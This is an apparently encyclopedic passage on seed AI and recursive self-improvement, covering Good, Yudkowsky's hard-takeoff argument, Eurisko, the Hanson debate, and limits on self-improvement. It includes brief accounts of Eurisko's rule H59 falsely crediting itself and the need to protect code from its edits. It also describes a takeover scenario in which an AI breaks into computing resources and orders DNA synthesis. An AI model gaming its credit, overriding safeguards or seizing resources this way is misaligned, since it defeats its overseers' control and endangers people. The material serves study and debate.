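# Seed AI: programs that rewrite their own code, and who should build one

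## What a seed AI is

A seed AI is a computer program built to improve its own design repeatedly, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It starts out less capable than the people who wrote it. If the process works, it overtakes them, and by then most of the design is its own work. LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and reasoning, credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who used it in plans and essays from 1999 onwards. Researchers today more often speak of recursive self-improvement, in which a change in one round makes the system better at finding the next change. The part of the system that proposes, tests and accepts changes is its improvement mechanism. Each new version is the successor of the version that produced it.

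A seed AI is called a "seed" because its developers write only enough of it for the program to continue the work itself. They do this instead of trying to write a whole machine of human ability, and they accept that they will not have written the final program and may not understand it.

### From Good's argument to the seed

The idea that machines might build better machines is about as old as the electronic computer. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that automata have a critical size. Machines below that size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build others of equal or greater complexity, in a process that can become "explosive". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses this idea as the starting point for a theory of self-improving language models. In 1951 Alan Turing predicted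 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this remark at the start of a line of argument that leads to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs.

Before offering an argument, Good described a route to a machine that could design its successor. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he identified the hard part as building a machine with "the latent intelligence of a small lizard". Going from there to a baby would cost many times more, but going from a baby to a baby Newton would add only a few per cent. People would then educate the machine, teach it "its own construction", and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so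 he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. This shifted the idea from a machine that designs another machine to one that works on itself.

Good (1965) gave the famous version three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design machines better than any human can, and the machines it designed would do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints in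 full.

The step from the definition to a better designer is almost a matter of logic, but the step from there to an explosion needs a further premise about how much each round gains. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes that premise from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose "proportionality thesis" holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the gains shrink from round to round instead, the machines can keep getting better and still level off. Good gave no reason to expect one pattern over the other.

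Good's argument starts with a machine that is already more intelligent than any human. His 1965 paper's account of how to build one consists of a theory of the brain and a guess that the machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) instead starts with a program that is "initially dumber than human" but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. The program then uses its added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it passes human ability.

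Yudkowsky argued that a program less intelligent than its programmers could still improve on their work, because source code is an AI's natural habitat. People have a visual cortex for pictures but no "codic cortex", in the plan's phrase, for programs, so a human programmer resembles a blind painter who works pixel by pixel. On this view, a program could be far worse than people in most respects and still be better at programming, the one skill that self-improvement requires. The argument rests on an analogy, and in 1999 there was little evidence for or against it.

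Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to need so much original programming that he at first wanted an open-source project with a whole industry behind it. In 2000 he switched to a private research team. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives a reason to expect that a crude start would be enough. Human general intelligence arrived late in evolution, so nearly all the machinery beneath it evolved without its help. An AI project can instead start with many simplified parts that already work together, "a complete but imbecilic mind", and use whatever intelligence that mind has to help build the rest.

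### Eurisko

Yudkowsky could point to one working program, Eurisko, by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. The plan describes it as "the best existing example of a seed AI". Eurisko was already old by then, as Lenat had conceived it in 1976 and published the main account of it in 1983.

Eurisko was a response to the disappointing results of its predecessor, AM. AM explored mathematics by making small, random-looking edits to pieces of code that each defined a mathematical concept in the programming language Lisp. It found many familiar concepts, then stopped making progress. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM's promise "was not borne out". Lenat explained in *EURISKO* that Lisp and mathematics fit each other so well that a short edit to a short definition often yields another sensible concept. Once AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page,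 such edits stopped producing sensible concepts so often.

AM had also never found new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. The obvious fix was to let the heuristics rewrite one another, but for years the results were terrible because each heuristic was a block of code that could run to more than a page. In Eurisko, Lenat split each heuristic into dozens of small labelled slots (when to consider it, when it truly applies, what to print at the end, and so on), which cut the average piece of code in a slot from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce usable heuristics. Because heuristics have the same format as the concepts they work on, a heuristic can operate on other heuristics.

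In one example of this loop, Eurisko generalised a rule called H12 by replacing an AND with an OR in its conditions, because H12 had often succeeded and another rule recommended generalising whatever succeeds. The new rule was triggered far more often but was useful no more often. Eurisko deleted it, then wrote several rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. It permanently kept one of them, a ban on replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and so changed how it would revise its rules in future.

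Eurisko's public triumph was in Traveller, a wargame in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships under rules that fill several booklets. The game's designers had calculated that about 20 huge ships were best, and most entrants agreed. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow, thickly armoured and armed with many small missiles, and it won the national tournament in 1981. After the organisers changed the rules, a quite different Eurisko fleet won in 1982. The journalist George Johnson reported that Eurisko won the first tournament "with some help" from Lenat. That help was substantial. Over 1,300 hours of computing, Lenat went through the results every morning, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Lenat readily granted that the discoveries were loopholes in the rulebook rather than insights into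 naval warfare.

Eurisko stalled in other domains, including mathematics, where it started with about 200 concepts and considered a thousand more in some 500 hours. It kept 200 of them, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot, but found no powerful heuristic specific to mathematics. It failed more seriously at changing its own code. Lenat had stored its control loop as editable data so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but he reported that "this has always resulted in bugs". Eurisko also replaced a slow equality test with a fast one in parts of its code. A few of these changes were improvements, but most were bugs. Lenat's explanation was that a large program holds thousands of parts in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", which a blind change almost always upsets.

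Eurisko, the nearest thing to a seed AI in the twentieth century, wrote a rule called H59 that soon had nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually had to protect a small region that nothing else in the system could modify.

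Nearly all of this comes from Lenat's own account. Yudkowsky, an admirer, conceded that the results were "controversial and may have been mildly exaggerated", and noted that later AI projects hardly reused the design, probably because it was complicated and the source code was not public. Eurisko supports a fairly modest claim, that a program can improve some of the rules it uses to improve itself when it works in a domain that suits it and a person removes bad results every morning.

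### Four kinds of improvement

Discussions of self-improving AI conflate several things that have very different consequences. The difference is easiest to see in an example adapted from *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent repairs faulty software but habitually submits its repairs untested.

Suppose the agent's developers train it every night on corrected versions of the day's mistakes, and it makes fewer of them. The agent learns, as nearly all modern AI does, but people chose every rule by which it learns. Practice makes it better at repairing software but doesn't change the training method.

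Now suppose the agent goes through its own records, finds the habit, and adds a line to its standing instructions that requires a test before each submission. It has edited itself, and the edit lasts. But the agent looks for its next flaw in the same way as before, so the gain does not by itself lead to another. (Self-editing need not bring any gain at all. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code merely to escape detection.)

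A seed AI is a program that improves its own improvement mechanism. Suppose an agent chooses its own training examples, and has so far revised its method of choosing by counting failures and proposing a single new rule. It then replaces this revision procedure with a search that tries several candidate rules and compares the results. Every later revision uses the better procedure, and only this kind of change lets one gain make the following gains larger.

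Finally, a laboratory may use its current AI to help build the next one. For example, an engineer asks the model to write code that filters training data for its successor, then checks the result. This is also a loop, since a better model is more useful for building models. But the loop still depends on people to choose the experiments, computers that someone has to buy, and training runs that take time. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast the loop runs, because writing code may not have been what slowed the work.

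### What a present-day system can rewrite

In LessWrong's short definition, a seed AI rewrites "its own source code". This fits Eurisko, which consisted entirely of code, better than it fits present-day systems, because most of their abilities do not reside in code that anyone wrote.

A modern AI agent consists of a trained model and a scaffold. The model's weights, an enormous collection of numbers adjusted during training, determine its responses. The scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts, tools and memory that let the model carry out tasks rather than only produce text. An agent can rewrite its scaffold much as a person edits a document. Zhang and colleagues sort existing systems by the layer they change, and most of the layers belong to the scaffold. For instance, Reflexion feeds written criticism of its failures back into its next attempt, SkillRL builds a library of reusable skills,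 and the Darwin Gödel Machine edits the code that runs the agent.

A system can't correct its weights by hand as it can its code, because no line among them reads "test before submitting". It changes them by training, or by a blind method such as mutating them and keeping the variants that score well. A system named GENOME does roughly this with a small add-on set of weights. A model can also rewrite its successor indirectly by writing, selecting or grading the examples for its next round of training, though it may not be able to foresee what the successor will be like.

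The improvement mechanism is built from these same components. It may be a prompt that asks for better prompts, a program that runs trials, or a rule for choosing data. The same line of text can both do the system's job and revise how the system does it, so whether it counts as part of the improvement mechanism depends on its role. To modify itself completely, a system would need a usable description of all its parts, including its weights, and Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have one. An agent that rewrites only its scaffold still relies on the same unchanged model for every new idea.

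### When improvement counts as recursive

The most exact recent definition comes from the survey by Pu and colleagues, published in October 2026. It divides improvement into four stages: the system diagnoses a weakness, proposes changes that might fix it, evaluates them (also checking that nothing else has got worse), and implements those that pass. Many systems do all four, but under this definition the process is recursive only when the system also applies the four stages to the rule by which it updates itself, and then uses the revised rule in later rounds.

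The survey puts this in symbols. Let *h* be the system's way of doing its tasks, *B* the choices that govern how it learns (what data, what objective, what training method), and *U* the procedure that revises those choices. 𝒜 is the learning process under the current *B*, *E* is new experience, *F* is feedback on results, and *t* counts the rounds:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

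The first line is ordinary learning. In the second line, the current procedure *U* produces new learning choices. It also produces a new version of itself, which makes the process recursive.

This definition excludes software that automatically picks learning algorithms and their settings, because it revises *B* using a fixed search rule. It also excludes Promptbreeder, which evolves prompts together with the prompts that mutate them, because the rule for changing the mutation prompts is fixed. Eurisko seems to meet the definition in part. It revised its rules for making rules and went on using the revised rules, but the control loop that ran everything remained as Lenat had written it.

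The definition is otherwise broad. A person may still approve each change. The system only has to aim at lasting gains, so one that rewrites its update rule without improving still qualifies. To show that a new rule helps, Pu and colleagues ask for a controlled comparison in which the old and new rules each continue to produce updates under comparable conditions. A rising score on a benchmark, the fixed set of tasks that researchers use to grade a system, is weaker evidence because the score might have risen just as fast under the old rule.

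That gap probably explains why two surveys from the same year can seem to disagree, since a system can edit its mechanism without getting much better at improving itself. Pu and colleagues discuss systems such as Hyperagents that already edit their own improvement procedure. Zhang and colleagues, writing in July, used a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that runs from self-modification through "weak" to "strong" self-improvement. They judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong level, where a system gets better at improving itself and the feedback loop has no obvious limit.

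The oldest dispute about seed AI is whether that gap closes, and how quickly. In 2013 Yudkowsky recast it as a question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a system gets for the intelligence it reinvests in its own design. Some expect the first program past a certain point to get far ahead of everyone else before people can react. Others expect a gradual speed-up across many firms, or a plateau. A second dispute concerns the goal system, the part of an AI that determines which outcomes it works towards. If each version builds the next, the first version may set the goals of all later ones, or its goals may drift or break along the way. A third dispute is who, if anyone, should build a seed AI. Good wanted a single machine under the United Nations. Within about a year, Yudkowsky went from favouring an open-source industry to favouring a small private team.

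## The case that one self-rewriting program could outgrow its makers quickly

Yudkowsky gives the most dramatic answer to the question about returns, which is that a program would rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it before people could react. Writers on AI call this a hard takeoff or, in slang, "foom". He argued for it in 2008 in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In those posts, "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By 2013 Yudkowsky was less definite and allowed that the climb to superhuman ability might take anywhere from seconds to years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed a similar argument as a simple equation in *Superintelligence* (2014).

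### What a program brings to its own redesign

In 2008, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that tries to find a better routine for storing and retrieving its memories. The example shows what each claimed advantage of a machine mind would add to one round of improvement.

If a seed AI's memory works poorly, it can read the code responsible, record every step of a recall, find the step that fails, and change it in a copy. This makes faults easy to diagnose, and mistakes are easy to undo because the old version still exists. A person with a poor memory can't inspect the neurons responsible, and Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002 that people can't observe how they form a memory or divide their attention either.

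The change also has to work, and for this Yudkowsky relied on the sense for code that people lack. In the 2002 version, the AI would perceive structure in everything from a simplified teaching language to the machine code of its own chips, so more of its proposed changes would succeed. The nearest evidence at the time was the optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. An expert may still beat a compiler on a short piece of code, but compilers do most of this work because people find it tedious. Language models have since learned to program by training on text, without a purpose-built sense for code. This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion about programming more than his reason for it.

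A program running on fast hardware would spend less time thinking in each round of rewriting. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip carries out billions of sequential steps in that time. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would cover the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. Such a mind could design a new memory routine almost at once, but it would still have to wait for any test that takes an hour in the outside world.

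Added hardware would make earlier improvements more valuable, since the improved routine would run on more machines. In the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, the prefrontal part of the brain grew about sixfold relative to body size. In 2002, computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months, a pace that produces a sixfold increase in 3.9 years. A project with money could also rent more hardware.

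Finally, copies of the AI could test many candidate routines at once and share learned skills without having to teach each other. Yudkowsky rates this advantage lowest. He thinks larger or faster minds help more than additional minds do, and better-designed minds help most of all, since no number of chimpanzees can do one person's intellectual work. He admits to "considerable handwaving" about how these benefits compare.

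Yudkowsky also warned that a real AI would not automatically have the virtues of ordinary software. The first advantage looks much weaker now, because a present-day model can't read its weights as it can read code. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) foresaw this, predicting minds made mostly of learned coefficients, but allowed that such an AI could still build a better successor.

### Improving the improver

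The abilities described so far are those of a very good engineer, and they would not by themselves cause an intelligence explosion. The argument depends on the distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2002 between weak and strong self-improvement.

Natural selection produced better and better brains, but its method, random variation followed by the survival of whatever worked, stayed much the same. Human culture then grew at an accelerating rate because knowledge helps people find more knowledge, but their brains stayed roughly the same for tens of thousands of years. Both are weakly self-improving processes, in which a fixed improver works on a growing stock of genes or ideas. In a strongly self-improving process, the improver also gets better. For example, an AI that installs its new memory routine has a better memory for its next attempt at self-improvement.

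Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $300 over 30 years if the owner spends each payment. If the bond cost $100 and the owner reinvests every payment at the same rate, the interest comes to about $1,645. In symbols, the first arrangement gives steady growth at a rate *m*, and the second gives growth that depends on the amount *y* already accumulated:

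$$y = mt \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = my, \quad\text{so that}\quad y = e^{mt}$$

The same reasoning gives more extreme results when the original trend is already exponential. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5. The series adds up to 36 months, by which time the speed is infinite. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky asked what happens "when computers are doing the research", a question he found "horrifyingly naive" by 2008. He expects better algorithms to matter far more than faster chips. But he still held that a trend measured while the researchers stayed the same is a poor guide to what happens once they speed up.

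Whether the program keeps finding better algorithms depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps it make the next. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If each gain in intelligence had been many times harder than the last, progress towards the human brain should have slowed drastically. Blind selection kept producing gains at a fairly steady pace, so a designer that improves with every gain should produce them faster and faster.

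Yudkowsky called his summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified" and said that the selection pressure for intelligence probably increased over the course of human evolution. If it did, each step took more selection than the one before, and returns could have been falling even though the pace was steady. The inference is also weaker because the record ends at the human level, whereas a hard takeoff would happen above it.

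### The chain reaction

A loop of this kind does not necessarily lead to runaway growth. A compiler that optimises its own code may become 50% faster, but running it on itself again brings no further gain, because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) notes that a process that feeds back into itself can stall "for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. Eurisko got through a few rounds of self-improvement before it stalled.

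Yudkowsky illustrated how similar loops can end differently with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new splits that each split causes. If *k* is 0.5, a thousand splits cause 500 more, then 250, and the total never exceeds 2,000. If *k* is 2, the same thousand splits lead to more than a million in the tenth round alone.

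A much smaller difference is enough. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contrasts a *k* of 0.9994 with a *k* of 1.0006. After 10,000 rounds, a thousand neutrons fall to two or three at the lower value and multiply to about 400,000 at the higher one. Fermi's team approached this threshold by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off, until a final pull of twelve inches raised *k* to 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before Fermi stopped the reaction after 28 minutes.

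It doubled so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, as the products of earlier splits decay. Without these, *k* was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than the late neutrons arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before its next improvement would also improve slowly. In a hard takeoff, the AI finds enough improvements in its own code, and in computers it can get immediately, to keep *k* well above 1 without waiting.

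On this view, an AI could work on itself for years with little progress, and then a change that required no cleverness could set off rapid improvement. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then rents, or breaks into, 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the changes would take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement also runs on the larger system and is more likely to lead to others, much as extra uranium gives each neutron more atoms to hit.

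Yudkowsky noted that the comparison fails in one important respect, because neutrons are interchangeable but no one can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. An AI would have only an average *k*, which might fall as the easy changes ran out. Fermi had also calculated beforehand that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, and no one has a theory that would allow the same calculation for a mind. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea" where self-improvement becomes open-ended, or how fast it would go from there.

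### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom treats improvement as a continuous process. Its rate equals the design effort that goes into the system, which he calls optimization power, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. With *I* for intelligence, *O* for effort and *R* for resistance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve the system. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to supply most of it, and from then on the effort rises with the system's intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, reports Bostrom's conclusion that effort will probably rise and resistance to improvement will probably fall, so a fast or medium takeoff is likely, although a slow one remains possible.

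Growth after the crossover depends on how *R* changes. If we assume, for simplicity, that the system does all its own design work and that *O* equals *I* in suitable units, the equation gives a few cases.

| Resistance as ability rises | Rate of improvement | Time needed for each doubling of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (*R* = 1/*I*) | *I*² | Half as long as the one before |
| Stays the same (*R* = 1) | *I* | Always the same |
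| Rises in proportion (*R* = *I*) | 1 | Twice as long as the one before |
| Rises with the square (*R* = *I*²) | 1/*I* | Four times as long as the one before |

Ability becomes infinite in a finite time only in the top row. In the second and third rows, and under every law between them, it grows without limit but doesn't explode. This challenges one of Yudkowsky's best-known claims, that a self-improving AI should either level off or explode. He argued that only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would carry it through the "soft takeoff keyhole", the narrow range in which people would experience steady progress. A reader made a similar objection to *Hard Takeoff*, that *m* in the bond equation can take any value and no particular value separates fast from slow.

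Yudkowsky's best defence is about timescales rather than the shape of the curve. He argued that most possible AIs would be far too fast or far too slow for people, just as most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for them. Another reader answered that people will do all the early work on the AI and keep building parts for it afterwards, so the process starts out tied to the human pace. That seems right while people supply a large share of the effort, but Yudkowsky's defence gets stronger as their share shrinks.

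The equation doesn't determine which row is correct. Bostrom offers no unit of intelligence, so no one can measure *R*. A participant in the reading group, quoted in *Superintelligence 6*, thought the chapter's case for a fast takeoff was weak. The reasons for expecting low resistance were mainly stocks of unused hardware and unread human writing. An AI can exploit these only once, and the participant thought developers had probably used them up already, so the argument depended on an enormous rise in effort.

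### What has to be true

The argument requires that resistance to improvement (*R* in Bostrom's equation) rise more slowly than the program's ability (*I*). Otherwise, the pace of improvement will never pick up. A hard takeoff also requires either that resistance stay nearly flat or fall, or that improvement start very fast.

The history of science raises a problem for this premise. Yudkowsky suspects that in many fields, exponentially growing investment has produced roughly constant progress each year. He blames social factors, which he thinks reduce the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive. He also mentions a simpler explanation, that later discoveries are harder than earlier ones. The difference matters because a single AI, having no colleagues, would avoid the first problem but would face the second just as people do.

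A hard takeoff also requires an AI that needs little from outside. Recursive self-improvement in general does not, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even where people still do almost all the work. Yudkowsky expects independence because an AI would choose the investments with the quickest returns. A chip factory that multiplied its ability a hundredfold in a year would be a worse choice than code changes that added 0.1% an hour, which would compound to more than 6,000-fold over the same year. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the AI succeeds for 8,760 hours in a row and can tell which changes are improvements by thinking and computing alone. The reader who foresaw minds made of coefficients objected that an AI must test its hypotheses against the world, and gave the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, as an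 example of what testing can involve.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI acts on the physical world only after it is far ahead. By then it can predict how proteins fold, so it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery. AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without redesigning itself. Predicting structures is evidently much easier than the rest of the scenario, and the ability to do it is a poor guide to how close a system is to a takeoff.

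Finally, the gains have to stay within one system. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that a cascade of improvements can't spread through human brains, because no one can rewrite them. That explains why people would fall behind, but not why other AIs would. His case for that depends on a fast takeoff. If a program pulls ahead within days, its rivals have no time to copy it, but if it takes years, its methods can leak or be sold. Hanson mainly disputed the premise that the gains would stay within one system.

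In 2013 Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving program left to itself would either get stuck or take off. Perhaps only a narrow band of programs in between would make slow, steady and significant progress, and even those would be moving towards takeoff. This prediction can be tested before any takeoff happens, because programs that kept improving themselves at a modest pace for a long time, without help and without speeding up, would be evidence against his argument.

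## The case that self-improvement will be gradual, shared or bounded

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each one to make the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history had a lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy. He argued that anyone who would refuse to invest in UberTool needs a reason to expect more from a small team's self-improving program.

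### Engelbart's tools

The closest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals working versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to build better ones, as he had planned. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had apparently not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. He thought a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

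Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools barely helped with the work that mattered. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work is struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. The rest of the work is finding good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a computer mouse can't change. Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome might have been different if each click had raised the user's IQ by a point.

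His other calculation considers a team that produces only 1% of the progress it uses. If the team makes itself 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by just 0.5%, because the other 99% still comes from chip makers and other researchers at the old pace. To get far ahead of the rest of the world, a project would have to do most of that outside work itself, and Yudkowsky thought only a project whose tool was a mind could do that.

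Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about why Engelbart's team could not have pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, but disagreed about whether the same reasoning applied to an AI. Hanson also objected that Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to a mind's own design. He argued that many earlier innovations had opened something new to deliberate improvement, yet the growth rate had hardly ever changed as a result. Yudkowsky answered that recursion is a matter of degree. In his example of the chip maker Intel, the loop is strong if much more computing power would speed up the company's research enormously, and weak if it would help only slightly. Hanson complained that this gave no way to tell "enormously" from "slightly", and the debate never produced a numerical threshold.

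### Content, copying and trade

Hanson argued that intelligence depends mostly on content, which includes facts, such as the capital of France, and anything else in a system that helps it attend to the right patterns. He found support in Lenat, who concluded after Eurisko that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a vast store of common-sense knowledge written by hand, though Yudkowsky thought he was wasting his life on it. If lack of content is what limits AI, a brilliant new design gains little by itself, and a loner who starts from scratch will rarely beat an established group whose members share what they have accumulated.

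Competitors also affect whether the gains spread. Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the leader pulls ahead. A lead tends to grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when one win makes the next easier, but it tends to shrink when rivals buy from each other, when information leaks, and when shared standards let them use what leaks. The first organisms of the kind alive today seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth. Farming and industry left far more room for followers, mainly because information leaked more easily, according to Hanson. In a 1999 essay he had criticised futurists for imagining self-sufficient space colonies and factories. Small isolated groups do become more capable, but groups that trade stay far ahead of them.

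Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade what they know, because two AIs with different designs would each store a concept such as "apple" in a form the other couldn't read. In 2008, people building a new AI system usually had it learn from standard examples rather than import another system's knowledge. Hanson thought this was because researchers care more about publishing than about compatibility, and he expected commercial software to converge on standards as other technologies had.

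Yudkowsky's stronger reply is that AIs that trade improvements might take off together and leave people behind, since no one can rewrite a human brain. If Hanson is right, there is no danger of a single winner, but people could still lose control to an economy of machines.

Yudkowsky also argued that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own work. In his example, several states run emulated human minds at 10,000 times normal speed, and one state finds a way to make them think 50% faster fifty minutes before its rivals do. Fifty minutes is nearly a year at that speed, so the state gains almost half a year of extra research, in which it may find the next improvement. In today's computer industry, a 50% improvement in a laboratory doesn't matter until a company builds a new factory to use it. Hanson accepted that automation would increase but saw no reason for one group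 to end up with all of it, since each group could automate a different step and buy the rest.

Language models have since undermined claims by both men. Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content, and language models do so by training on enormous amounts of text. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design, and modern AI resembles that recipe much more than it resembles Cyc. Yudkowsky's barrier to trade also looks weak, since one model can learn from text that a quite different model wrote.

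Neither prediction about who gets ahead fits the record well so far. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Lambert accepts that self-improvement is real and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff.

### Can a single mind improve without limit?

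The second objection is that self-improvement has a ceiling. By 2007, programs designed to improve themselves had been stalling for half a century. Some researchers had concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) examined whether the failures justified such a general conclusion.

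Hall asked whether there is a threshold above which a mind can go on improving itself indefinitely. He compared this with the discovery that a computer above a fairly low level of complexity is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run. Building an equal would not prove that a mind had passed the threshold, because people might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might build another, without either being able to build a more intelligent one.

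Hall estimated that ten years of hardware progress would make a human-level AI a thousand times faster, so that it could read a book in a second and complete a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. That speed wouldn't prove that it could have ideas beyond the reach of a person with enough time.

The evidence from nature at first seems to count against runaway self-improvement. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and individual people do not improve exponentially. Theory also gives reason for doubt, because every learner needs a bias, an inclination to consider some explanations before others. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, and the learner is more likely to get stuck on a mediocre answer.

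Hall's best evidence against a limit on self-improvement is science. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow set in their ways and die, yet there is no obvious upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. A community contains people with many different biases, some of which will suit the problem. Alfred Wegener could still pursue continental drift when most geologists rejected it. Hall concluded that unlimited improvement is possible, and that a machine with human-level intelligence could achieve it by imitating a scientific community.

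That conclusion supports Good's premise, but not the idea that one program would race ahead alone. Hall thought that AIs would first have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community, so any takeoff would be slower than others feared. A computer could run the whole community, but Hall's argument depends more on variety than on numbers, and a thousand copies of one program would share the same bias.

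Some of his other reasons for calm now look weak. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists programming first, ahead of mathematics and research, among the abilities that now make recursive self-improvement seem plausible.

### Theorems and ceilings

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a much longer list of obstacles. They vary greatly in strength, from mathematical theorems to analogies and guesses.

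| Obstacle | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Some problems have no general method of solution | Theorem | All the problems that people can solve |
| No test can tell, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour (Rice's theorem) | Theorem | Tests of particular programs, or of programs designed to be easy to check |
| Averaged over all possible problems, no search method beats any other ("No Free Lunch") | Theorem | Real problems, which have patterns that a search can exploit |
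| Some solvable problems take too long to solve exactly | Depends on an assumption about how hard they are | Good approximate answers |
| Matter and energy can support only so much computation | Follows from physics | An enormous distance above present machines |
| A mind may always be too complex for itself to understand | Conjecture | Improvement one part at a time |

A theorem by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney bears most directly on seed AI. Suppose that a program *P*₁ writes a better program *P*₂, which writes *P*₃, and so on, with nothing coming in from outside. Let *K*(*P*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *P*. Anyone who has the first program and the number *n* can recover the *n*th program by running the process, so its shortest description can't be much longer than those two things together:

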